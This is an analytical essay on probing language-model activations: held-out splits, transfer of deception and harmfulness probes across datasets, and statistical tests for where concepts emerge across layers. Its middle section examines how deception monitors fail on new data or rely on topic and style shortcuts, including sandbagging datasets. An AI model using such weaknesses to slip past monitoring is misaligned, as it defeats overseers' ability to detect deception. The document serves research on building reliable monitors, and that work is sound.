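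If a layer only amplifies a cue that a linear probe can already read from the embedding, adding that layer doesn't improve the combined probe. The method also doesn't penalise a layer for losing information that the embedding contains. Ordinary subtraction would give a poor score to a layer that kept only the parts of speech that the word alone doesn't determine, even though identifying those requires context.

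With ordinary subtraction, ELMo's layer 1 provides 0.20 bits of information about detailed part-of-speech tags and layer 2 provides 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures are 0.21 and 0.20, so most of layer 1's apparent advantage came from information that was already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information seems to fade in later layers under ordinary subtraction, but the part that the embedding lacks persists much deeper.

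When a concept belongs to a whole text, the embedding has to include all of the text's words. Hewitt and colleagues did this for the sentiment of film reviews by averaging over each sentence. ELMo's first layer added 0.17 bits of information about sentiment beyond the word vectors, where a balanced two-way label holds 1 bit. On Leung's plain prompts, the embedding alone already gives the right answer every time, so a layer could add almost nothing. His curve is therefore flat because the templates are simple, and sentiment in ordinary writing may depend much more on the layers.

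## Deception and harmfulness probes: which held-out data count

Leung tested his probes on new adjectives, but in the same sentence templates he had used for training. A probe could pass that test and still fail on ordinary writing, so the value of a held-out score depends on what the held-out examples share with the training examples. This matters especially for probes that monitor AI systems for deception or harmful requests, because they have to work on text that differs from anything in their training data.

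### Random examples, whole groups and whole datasets

Held-out data are usually a random share of the examples. Testing on them exposes a probe that has only fitted the noise in a small sample, but it doesn't help much when the examples come in related groups. Suppose a dataset contains ten dialogues from each of 30 scenarios, and the model lies in only some of the scenarios. A random split puts dialogues from nearly every scenario on both sides, so the probe can learn which scenarios involve lying without learning to detect lies.

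A grouped split prevents this by keeping all the examples from one scenario, question or template on the same side. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used one in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, where they probed models for the factors behind judgements of blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally. Their invented stories cover eight types of scenario, and they trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth.

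But groups from the same dataset still have a lot in common. If the deceptive answers throughout a dataset are longer than the honest ones, or concern more dangerous topics, a probe can use that cue in every scenario. Testing on a new dataset, built in a different way, removes cues peculiar to the first one but not cues that both share.

### When grouping changes almost nothing

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. With random splits, AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the five models. Keeping all the examples of a question on the same side of the split lowered AUROC by at most 0.0192, and by less than 0.007 in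 most models.

The design probably explains why grouping made so little difference. Each question came with both a correct and a wrong answer, so recognising the question didn't reveal the label. Grouping matters more when the examples in a group tend to share a label. It did matter in another part of the study, where a control comparison contained identical or very similar pairs of activations that leaked between training and test data until Zolfaghari grouped them.

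That control revealed a shortcut that grouping can't remove. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data, with no difference in honesty between them. Probes distinguished these copies with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward. Fine-tuning alone therefore makes the copies distinguishable, and a probe could identify the "dishonest" copy without detecting anything related to dishonesty.

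A new dataset doesn't remove this fingerprint either. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the original probes kept an AUROC above 0.99 in four models and reached 0.91 in the fifth. But the activations still came from the same two fine-tuned copies, so the fingerprint was present in both datasets.

Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from the fingerprint because the two directions have an average cosine similarity below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because each pair of fine-tuned copies may have its own fingerprint. The direction that separates the two control copies needn't resemble the fingerprint that separates the honest and dishonest copies.

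The direction also failed on 106 reworded questions, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on how the questions are worded. But MMLU questions differ from the training questions far more than the paraphrases do, so wording alone doesn't explain why the direction succeeded on MMLU and failed on the paraphrases.

### Deception probes on a second dataset

Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, reported in 2025 that linear probes could distinguish honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. In August 2026, another researcher reproduced Apollo's nine published values exactly from its released scores, then tested similar probes on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

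The researcher used three of Apollo's datasets, which cover roleplaying (287 dialogues), insider trading (171) and sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test (932). The researcher ran each model on responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, and took activations from 27.5 per cent of the way through the network, matching Apollo's choice of layer 22 out of 80. The researcher then averaged the activations over each response and trained a logistic regression probe on them.

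On held-out dialogues from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. The researcher then tested every probe on the two datasets it wasn't trained on, which gave 30 tests across the five models. The average AUROC on these tests was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

That average combines two kinds of failure. Probes trained on roleplaying ranked the sandbagging responses in nearly the reverse order, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52. The reversal occurred in all five models, but they all processed the same text, so any misleading cue in it could have affected them all.

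These results don't show that Apollo's probes fail on the larger model, as the researcher acknowledges. The small models were reading another model's lies, not telling their own. The roleplaying check on Llama-3.1-8B also reached only 0.9365, just below the minimum of 0.94 the researcher had set in advance. The researcher also tested only one layer, which is a limitation because Apollo had found that its insider-trading results depended on the layer. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* makes that point in a rerun of Apollo's method on Qwen 3.5-4B, where transfer between types of deception also fell below chance.

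A follow-up by the same researcher shows that the reversal depends on which tokens the probe reads. In Llama-3.2-3B, it compared averaging over the whole response with averaging over the last four tokens, using a separate probe for each. It also replaced every sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on roleplaying.

| Tokens averaged | Original sandbagging responses | Fixed sentence |
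|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The reversal on the original responses disappears when the probe reads only the last four tokens, although the score is still poor at 0.577. Apollo's released settings exclude the earlier reasoning from scoring, while the whole-response average includes it. The smaller replication therefore differed from Apollo's method in a way that clearly affects transfer.

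The follow-up also found a strong topic cue in the sandbagging data. Most of the deceptive answers are to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, while most of the honest ones are to MMLU questions. The source benchmark alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 even in the smallest model, but much of that performance may come from the topic.

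### How a shared concept can give a reversed score

Two datasets can share a concept even when a probe trained on one scores far below 0.5 on the other. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, one for deception and one for style, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class. In dataset A, deceptive answers are on average 1 higher on deception and 2 higher on style than honest ones. The best linear probe weights style twice as heavily as deception and has an AUROC of 0.94.

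In dataset B, deceptive answers are again 1 higher on deception but 2 lower on style. The standardised gap for the probe from A is then

$$\frac{1\times1+2\times(-2)}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2}}=-\frac{3}{\sqrt5}\approx-1.34$$

This gives an AUROC of 0.17. Yet the deception coordinate alone would score 0.76 on both datasets. A probe trained on equal amounts of A and B would recover that coordinate, because the style differences cancel.

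Real probes can depend on style in this way. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on plain text from Gemma 3 models and tested them on text in eight styles, such as pirate talk and slang. In the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance on some styles. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest.

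Better performance on new styles doesn't show that a probe detects lies. In Kumar's main dataset, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions honestly or falsely, but in 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probe identified these examples just as well as real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both in the two models Kumar checked. It therefore detects the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than whether the answer is false.

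Kumar also tested transfer among this dataset, a set of roleplayed deceptions and a benchmark called MASK, where the model contradicts its own estimated belief. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own dataset. The table shows the AUROCs on the other datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Roleplay | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies | MASK | 0.215 | 0.147 |
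| Roleplay | Instructed lies | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay | MASK | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Instructed lies | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Roleplay | 0.488 | 0.502 |

For some pairs of datasets, probes transfer in only one direction. A probe trained on roleplay detects instructed lies fairly well, but a probe trained on instructed lies is no better than guessing on roleplay. The two kinds of deception may share a signal that the roleplay data isolate better, or the roleplay probe may use a cue that also happens to occur in the instructed lies.

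### Harmfulness that seems to appear before training

Changing the test data can also change when a model seems to learn a concept. One group of researchers studied harmfulness in 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, saved at different points in training, so their curves have training time on the horizontal axis rather than depth. They read every checkpoint at layer 15 because it gave the highest AUROC in the finished model.

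At each checkpoint, they computed a difference-of-means direction between harmless and harmful prompts for each of seven categories of harm, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violations. They used about 1,000 harmful prompts per category for training and up to 150 for testing. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

On held-out prompts from the same sources, AUROC was about 0.9 or higher from the earliest checkpoints, when the model had learned almost nothing. This is probably because the two sources use different words, which even an untrained network can keep distinct. Someone who saw only the later checkpoints might have concluded instead that the model learns about harmfulness very early.

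The researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. In some categories, this lowered the early scores to about 0.6 to 0.8. The scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so some cue unrelated to training must have survived the rewriting in those categories.

They then tested the same directions on other datasets. The most informative comparison used harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same sentence structure. Scores were close to chance near initialisation and generally rose during training, which is a far more plausible learning curve than one that starts near its maximum.

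But paraphrasing the harmless versions raised the early-layer scores again. The paraphrases differed from the harmful prompts in sentence structure as well as content, so the directions could now use structure to separate them. Changing the dataset can therefore add misleading cues as well as remove them.

### Does a depth curve survive a new dataset?

A depth curve could keep its shape on a new dataset even if every score falls, so a claim about where a concept emerges might still hold when the probe transfers poorly. Testing this requires a cross-dataset score at every layer, but the August replication used only one layer.

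In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) studied language proficiency in 6,049 learner essays from nine collections in seven languages. They ran the essays through seven models that each turn a text into a single vector, and trained probes at every fifth layer to predict the writer's level, from beginner to advanced. They first tested the probes on a random fifth of the essays, then on one whole collection at a time.

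The table gives quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors most. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. The probe scores are averages over models, layers and types of probe. The baseline uses only essay length, sentence length and word length.

| Method | Random essays | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Length baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |

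When the probes are tested on new collections instead of random essays, their score falls by about 35 per cent, and their lead over the baseline shrinks from 0.141 to 0.043. The larger models do best in their middle layers on random essays, but on new collections the scores fluctuate irregularly with depth and the best model keeps changing from layer to layer. The middle-layer peak therefore isn't a general finding about proficiency.

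Part of the fall in the scores may come from the collections themselves. In the Italian collection, only 2 of 806 essays are above the lower-intermediate level, and kappa tends to be lower when the levels vary little, even if the errors are no larger. The probes may also have learned which languages and essay topics go with which levels, an association that doesn't help in a new collection.

In one model, Qwen3-4B, linear probes lost nearly all their ability to generalise after layer 25. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the model changes proficiency from a linear to a non-linear form around that depth. But the probes still worked to some extent on familiar collections in those layers. The same pattern could appear if the probes relied more on cues specific to a collection, without any change in how the model represents proficiency.

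In Kumar's results, the 95 per cent interval for the peak in Gemma 3 4B, found by resampling the examples, ran from layer 1 to layer 32 in a 34-layer model. When the peak is that uncertain within one dataset, a different peak on another dataset isn't evidence that the concept has moved.

Kumar also checked whether probes failed to transfer because the datasets had different best layers. Switching to the layer that worked best for the target dataset lowered the average transfer score by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and by 0.028 in the largest. Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception have different geometries. The result makes a simple layer mismatch less likely, but the best layer within one dataset may not be the best for transfer, so trying every layer would be a stronger test.

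The method used to fit the probe also affects transfer. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested detectors for unsafe prompts on nine models and seven benchmarks. They kept paired and templated prompts together in their ordinary splits, and also held out one whole benchmark at a time. At each layer, they measured how far a prompt lay towards the safe or unsafe side, using the distances to the two class means, the nearest training examples, or a boundary fitted by logistic regression. They then combined the measurements from all layers. The table shows AUROC averaged over the models.

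| Method | Familiar benchmarks | All new benchmarks | Three hardest new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| Nearest examples | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 |
| Fitted boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 |

The fitted boundary does much better than the class means on familiar benchmarks, but slightly worse on the three hardest new ones, by only 0.012. The class means also caught more unsafe prompts there (37.5 against 33.8 per cent) when Sim and Park allowed 5 per cent false alarms. A fitted boundary can use many small cues, and some of them evidently don't carry over to new benchmarks.

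Sim and Park also measured the standardised gap between safe and unsafe prompts in the last third of the layers. For the fitted boundary, the gap fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the three hardest benchmarks. Along the difference-of-means direction, it fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. The fitted boundary's training score is in-sample, which exaggerates the fall from 2.80.

These scores suggest that a fitted probe's score could rise at a late layer because the probe uses cues specific to the training mixture. They combine layers, so they don't show whether a depth curve keeps its shape. A single layer chosen on familiar data was also less reliable. The best single-layer probe, whose layer Sim and Park selected without using the new benchmark, scored 0.941 on familiar benchmarks but 0.842 on new ones.

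The blame study by Yu and colleagues is more encouraging. Their probes generally improved from the early to the middle layers and stayed accurate in the later ones. At most layers of the three larger models, they beat classifiers given only the words of the story. But the published curves combine results on invented stories, which tested the probes on new scenario types, with results on real Reddit stories, which Yu and colleagues split at random. A separate curve for the invented stories would show whether the rise holds for new scenario types.

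### Several concepts or a false one?

A probe that fails to transfer may still detect one form of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues, after testing 2,000 probes, that deception takes many forms and that different datasets need different probes. It recommends that organisations decide which threats concern them and build a probe for each. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* similarly proposes separate probes for lies that state something false and lies of omission.

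This is plausible, because a model that plays a dishonest character and a model that deliberately fails a test may have little in common internally. The labels can also differ in meaning. In the proficiency study, the label came from exam raters in some collections and from the course a learner was taking in another, so a perfect probe for one definition would make mistakes on the other.

A deception probe's failure on a new dataset is little evidence that there are several concepts of deception, because a probe that learned a shortcut would also fail. Under either explanation, a probe that works only on roleplaying can't support a claim about where a model represents deception in general.

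The reversed scores fit the shortcut explanation somewhat better. If two kinds of deception lay along unrelated directions, a probe for one would usually score near 0.5 on the other. Scores around 0.2 suggest that the datasets share a feature that correlates with deception in one and with honesty in the other. This evidence isn't conclusive, because even an arbitrary direction can score well above or below 0.5 when two classes lie far apart.

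Another of Kumar's arguments for a more complex representation doesn't rule out a single deception direction. A probe limited to the first principal component of the activations had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe with 50 components reached at least 0.994, which Kumar takes as decisive evidence against a single direction. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The first principal component is the wrong direction because PCA ignores the labels.

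Varying the kind of deception and the text format independently would better separate the two explanations. If only the format changes, a probe for one specific kind of deception should still work, while a probe that relies on the format should fail.

*Rift* (2026) tested probes across different formats for eliciting lies, and the results suggest that the formats share a signal. Within a model family, probes trained on one format had an average AUROC of 0.873 on another. Probes also transferred between families, though less well. To compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, *Rift* described each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 shared reference examples. The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and they lied only when instructed to, so the probes might be detecting the instruction. *Rift* also attributes part of the transfer to the structure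 of the prompts.

Anthropic varied the kind of lie instead, training lie detectors on half of its lie types and testing them on the other half. AUROC was about 0.95 on the types used in training and 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. The detectors therefore seem to have learned something that different lies share, along with much that is specific to the training types.

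## How to test a claim that a concept emerges late

Testing a probe on new kinds of text shows whether it has learned more than a shortcut, but not at which layer the concept appears, so a claim about depth needs separate tests. These tests work best in the order below, because a curve that turns out to be noise needs no further explanation.

All five steps use the same invented example. A researcher claims that a 32-layer model recognises sarcasm only around layer 20. The dataset has 400 messages, five sarcastic and five sincere on each of 40 topics. "What a joy to queue for three hours." is sarcastic, while the same sentence with "swim" in place of "queue" is sincere. After each message, the prompt asks whether the writer is pleased. The researcher reads the activation at the full stop that ends the message and finds that the distance between the class means grows from the first layer to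 the last. The researcher has already used control tasks, an untrained network and a second dataset to rule out simpler explanations, such as the probe detecting unpleasant activities rather than sarcasm.

### Step 1: Take the noise out of the distance

The measured distance between two class means is too large on average, because each mean contains random error. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity, and solve it by measuring the difference twice on independent data. *Representational models* describes the version many of them use, the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance.

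The researcher splits the topics into two halves, computes the difference between the class means in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences:

$$\widehat{d^2}=(\bar x_{A,1}-\bar x_{B,1})^\top(\bar x_{A,2}-\bar x_{B,2})$$

Each measured difference is the true difference $\delta$ plus an error, $\varepsilon_1$ in one half and $\varepsilon_2$ in the other. Both errors average zero. Because they are also independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

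$$\mathbb E\left[(\delta+\varepsilon_1)^\top(\delta+\varepsilon_2)\right]=\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\mathbb E[\varepsilon_1]^\top\mathbb E[\varepsilon_2]=\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The ordinary squared distance multiplies a single error $\varepsilon$ by itself, which adds a positive bias of $\mathbb E\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$. With no signal, the cross-validated distance averages zero, so about half the estimates are negative. The researcher should leave them negative, since rounding them up to zero would make the average too high again.

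Suppose the noise in the example has equal variance in 400 dimensions up to layer 12 and in 100 dimensions from layer 20 onward. The table shows the average value of each measure we would expect over many samples of this size.

| Layer | Ordinary squared distance | Cross-validated | Variance per dimension | Cross-validated ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
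| 12 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 9 |
| 28 | 160 | 144 | 16 | 9 |

At layer 4 the ordinary distance is entirely noise, and at layer 12 half of it is. Cross-validation removes the noise but not the effect of larger activations, so the third column keeps rising to the end. The last column corrects for activation size and stops rising at layer 20. In real data the variance differs between directions, and the Mahalanobis version accounts for this by placing the inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma_W^{-1}$ between the two differences. The result estimates the squared standardised gap along the best direction, but only approximately when there are more dimensions than texts.

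Splitting the data into $M$ independent parts raises the variance of the estimate by a factor of $M/(M-1)$, according to *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020). The variance doubles with two parts but rises by only 11 per cent with ten. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends averaging over different splits.

Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, discuss an alternative that needs no halves. It takes the average squared distance between examples from different classes and subtracts the average within the classes. For class means, this amounts to subtracting the expected noise from the ordinary squared distance:

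$$\lVert\bar x_A-\bar x_B\rVert^2-\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma_A+\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma_B}{n}$$

At layer 4 of the example, this gives $4-(400+400)/200=0$. In Caplette and Lippé's simulations, this alternative was usually a little more accurate than splitting, but it treats every text as independent. If messages on the same topic share errors, splitting by topic is safer.

### Step 2: Allow for having looked at 32 layers

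The researcher next trains a difference-of-means classifier on 20 topics (100 messages per class). She uses ten more topics to choose a layer and the last ten to test the classifier. The expected test accuracy is 50 per cent at layer 4, 57 at layer 8, 72 at layer 12 and 91 at layers 20 and 28.

With 100 test messages and no signal, accuracy at one layer averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 independent layers would average about 60 per cent. Real layers are correlated because each one adds to the residual stream it receives. If the 32 layers fluctuated like eight independent ones, the best would average about 57 per cent.

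Choosing the layer on separate data removes this bias from the reported score. In the example, layer 23 might score highest on the ten selection topics, with 94 per cent, and then score 91 on the test topics. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) rotates the roles to use all the data. For each of three test folds, it picks the layer that does best on the other two, then averages the three test scores. Picking the best layer on the test data instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Bajwa and Poesio choose the best layer within the training data, keep both texts of a pair together, and take the earliest layer if several tie.

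Selection has little effect on the result when the signal is strong. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, choosing each layer's direction on one held-out split and scoring it on another changed the best layer in only one of nine combinations of model and concept. Selection matters more for weak concepts, because a layer that reaches 60 per cent by chance can account for the whole finding.

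A permutation test shows which layers beat chance after correcting for the number of layers tested. The researcher shuffles the labels within each topic, retrains the classifier at every layer with the same shuffled labels, and records only the highest test accuracy among the 32 layers. After a thousand shuffles, a layer beats chance if its test accuracy with the real labels exceeds the 95th percentile of the recorded accuracies. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes this method for brain images, where the maximum is taken across locations instead of layers.

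The shuffle has to be the same at every layer, because separate shuffles would destroy the correlation between layers and set the threshold too high. *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* holds each shuffle fixed across locations for this reason. The score must also be on a comparable scale at every layer. With raw distances, the layers with the largest activations would produce nearly every maximum, so a real signal in an early layer could never reach the threshold.

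In the example, the threshold would be about 65 per cent if the layers were independent and about 62 per cent if they behaved like eight independent ones. Layer 12 passes both thresholds at 72 per cent, and layer 8 fails both at 57 per cent.

Other corrections can let a late signal cause false positives in early layers. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, simulated brain recordings with a real effect at some time points and none at others. As the real effect got stronger, the chance of a false positive at the points with no effect grew under the popular false-discovery-rate correction but stayed roughly constant under the maximum method. Finding an onset requires that stability because false positives do the most damage in the layers just before it.

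### Step 3: Find out how precise the onset and peak are

Layer 12 passed the threshold and layer 8 didn't, but this doesn't establish that sarcasm appears between them, because layer 8's score of 57 per cent is compatible with a weak signal. Rousselet makes the same point about onsets in time. An onset is a change from absence to presence, and testing each time point separately doesn't test for that change.

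To measure the uncertainty, the researcher draws 40 topics at random with replacement, so some repeat and about 15, on average, are left out. The researcher trains on the drawn topics, tests on the left-out ones, records the onset and peak layers, and repeats this a thousand times. The researcher draws whole topics rather than single messages because ten messages about queues provide less information than ten unrelated messages. Testing on left-out topics prevents copies of the same message from appearing in both training and test data.

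The results might be as follows.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Onset layer | 11 | 9 to 14 |
| Peak layer | 23 | 18 to 32 |
| Accuracy at layer 20 minus layer 12 | 19 points | 10 to 29 |
| Accuracy at layer 28 minus layer 20 | 0 points | −5 to 5 |

The peak could be almost anywhere in the last 15 layers, so the data don't support the claim that "sarcasm peaks at layer 23". The improvement from layer 12 to layer 20 is real for a classifier trained on this much data, but the comparison is fair only if the researcher chose the two layers before seeing the curve. Choosing the lowest-scoring early layer and the highest-scoring late layer afterwards would exaggerate the difference.

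*On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) derives the means and covariances of these distance estimates. Researchers who use distances instead of accuracy can use its formulas to test whether two distances differ.

A claim that one concept emerges before another also needs a direct test of the difference between their onsets, because the two onsets' separate confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. To compare when the brain registers different properties of a face, *How face perception unfolds over time* resamples the participants 1,000 times and computes the difference between two onsets in each resample. For a language model, the researcher would resample topics and use the same resampled topics for both concepts.

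The bootstrap doesn't correct a biased onset rule. A rule that marks the onset where the score crosses a threshold will usually place a gradual onset too late. Rousselet found that a simple change-point algorithm, which looks for a shift in the curve's average level, did better in his simulations than methods that test each point.

### Step 4: Train on more examples

The held-out scores so far come from 100 training messages per class. If the concept is harder to learn from early layers, more data will raise accuracy most at those layers. To test this, the researcher collects more messages and repeats the sweep at several training sizes. The table shows the expected accuracy on new messages.

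| Training messages per class | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 53% | 63% | 86% |
| 100 | 50% | 57% | 72% | 91% |
| 400 | 50% | 61% | 79% | 93% |
| 1,600 | 50% | 66% | 83% | 93% |
| Best attainable | 50% | 69% | 84% | 93% |

With 25 messages per class, a classifier at layer 8 is barely distinguishable from guessing, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that sarcasm is absent there. With 1,600, its accuracy reaches 66 per cent, and the advantage of layer 20 over layer 12 shrinks from 23 points to 10. So the original claim partly reflects how many examples a classifier needs. Layer 4 stays at chance whatever the sample size, as we would expect if the concept hasn't formed there.

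A larger test set also moves the apparent onset earlier. With 1,000 test messages instead of 100, the threshold from the permutation test falls from about 62 to 54 per cent, and layer 8 passes it even with 100 training messages per class.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this kind of learning curve into a single number. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. They agree on a probe and a training method. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at examples $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_S$ and there are $K$ classes, the total length in bits is

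$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Each label adds bits to the code, from almost none if the probe confidently predicts it to many if the probe is confidently wrong. A layer gets a short code if a probe learns the concept from few examples and ends up predicting it well.

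Sending the labels for 3,200 messages without a probe takes 3,200 bits. With probes and blocks that end at messages 50, 200, 800 and 3,200, the code takes about 3,050 bits at layer 8, 2,190 at layer 12 and 920 at layer 20, if the probes give well-calibrated probabilities.

Voita and Titov tested the method on part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, the task from Hewitt and Liang's study. Which recurrent layer had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48 per cent and layer 2 scored 97.31, while another seed gave 97.38 and 97.48. Description length differed clearly between the layers and ranked them the same way for every seed. In the main run, it was 96 kilobits at layer 1 and 115 at layer 2.

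Selectivity had favoured layer 2, so the two methods give different results. The random tags from the control task also had a shorter code at layer 1 (515 against 717 kilobits), which fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity helps probes there.

Description length is more stable than accuracy, but it combines how quickly a probe learns with how well it performs in the end. In the example, layer 8 shows almost no compression, even though a probe can detect some sarcasm there. For a claim about emergence, the separate learning curves are more useful than their total.

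### Step 5: Change the activation and watch the answer

The last step is activation patching, which tests what the model uses. At one layer, the researcher replaces a sincere message's activation at the full stop with the one from the matching sarcastic message. The model then continues to the question about whether the writer is pleased. If $m$ is the log-odds of "no" over "yes" in its answer, the share of the change that the patch transfers is

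$$r_\ell=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{sincere}}}{m_{\text{sarcastic}}-m_{\text{sincere}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means the model answered as if the whole message were sarcastic. The table shows invented patching results next to the accuracy of the probe trained on 1,600 messages per class.

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 50% | 66% | 83% | 93% | 93% |
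| Transfer at the full stop | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The patch already works at layer 12, so the claim that the model recognises sarcasm only around layer 20 is wrong. Between layers 12 and 20, sarcasm becomes easier for a linear classifier to detect, but the model can already use the information before then. At layer 28 the probe does as well as at any other layer, yet patching has almost no effect. By then the relevant information has already passed from the full stop to the later tokens, and the remaining layers don't read it from the full stop again.

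The result depends heavily on which token the researcher patches. If the researcher had patched the last token of the prompt, transfer would have approached 1 in the final layers for any concept that affects the answer, as it had to at the readout layer in Okamoto and Sarti's study.

Two controls guard against a misleading positive result. A patch from another sincere message should have little effect on the model's answer, and so should a random vector of the same length as the real difference. If either changes the answer much, the original patch may have disrupted the model. The test has to measure the model's answer, because deleting the probe's direction and measuring the separation again would be circular, as it was in Henry's ablations.

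A concept can be readable but appear unused for several reasons. It may be a by-product of other features, as with the exclusive-or of two unrelated facts. Later layers may read the same information from a different token or in a different form. There may also be several copies of the concept, so patching one leaves the answer unchanged even though the model relies on the concept. Researchers can check for copies by patching several tokens at once.

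Whether a model seems to use what a probe can read also depends on how it is tested. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects vectors into a model's activations and tests whether the model can report where they are. In a 32-billion-parameter model with the injection at layer 6, a probe at layer 24 was right 83.1 per cent of the time and the model only 37.7 per cent. When the injection setting was chosen to suit the model's own reports, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. The gap at layer 6 therefore shows that the model failed under one setting, not that it is generally unable to report where the vectors are.

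### Does manifold capacity avoid the need for held-out data?

Some researchers prefer manifold capacity, a measure that involves no trained probe. They project the activations onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. If $N^*$ is the number of dimensions at which this works about half the time, the capacity for two classes is $2/N^*$, so classes that stay separable in few dimensions have a high capacity.

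Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used capacity to follow a model through 256 multi-step logic problems. The capacity for a step's answer rose just before the model wrote that answer, then quickly fell to near a random baseline. A probe could still read the answer with over 90 per cent accuracy during the next two steps. Chun and colleagues conclude that a probe detects information the model retains, while capacity detects information that is ready for use.

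They argue that capacity avoids the problems of probes because it has no settings to tune and needs no train/test split. Having no settings is a real advantage. But without a split, capacity is an in-sample score, so even random labels have a positive capacity.

Cover's counting argument gives the size of this floor. A flat boundary through the origin can separate half of all labellings of $2M$ unstructured points in $M$ dimensions, so with $M$ examples in each of two classes, $N^*$ is about $M$ and the capacity is about $2/M$. Chun and colleagues use 128 examples per class, which puts the floor at about 0.016. The floor depends on the number of examples but not on the layer, so capacity is safer than an in-sample probe for comparing depths.

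Researchers can check this by shuffling the labels, with the same shuffle at every layer, and recomputing the capacity. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) reports this check for BERT, where the capacity of the shuffled classes stayed close to the theoretical floor. If the shuffled curve rises with depth in another model, the curve for the true labels needs to rise faster to support the claim. The sarcasm data have 200 messages per class, so their floor should be about 0.01.

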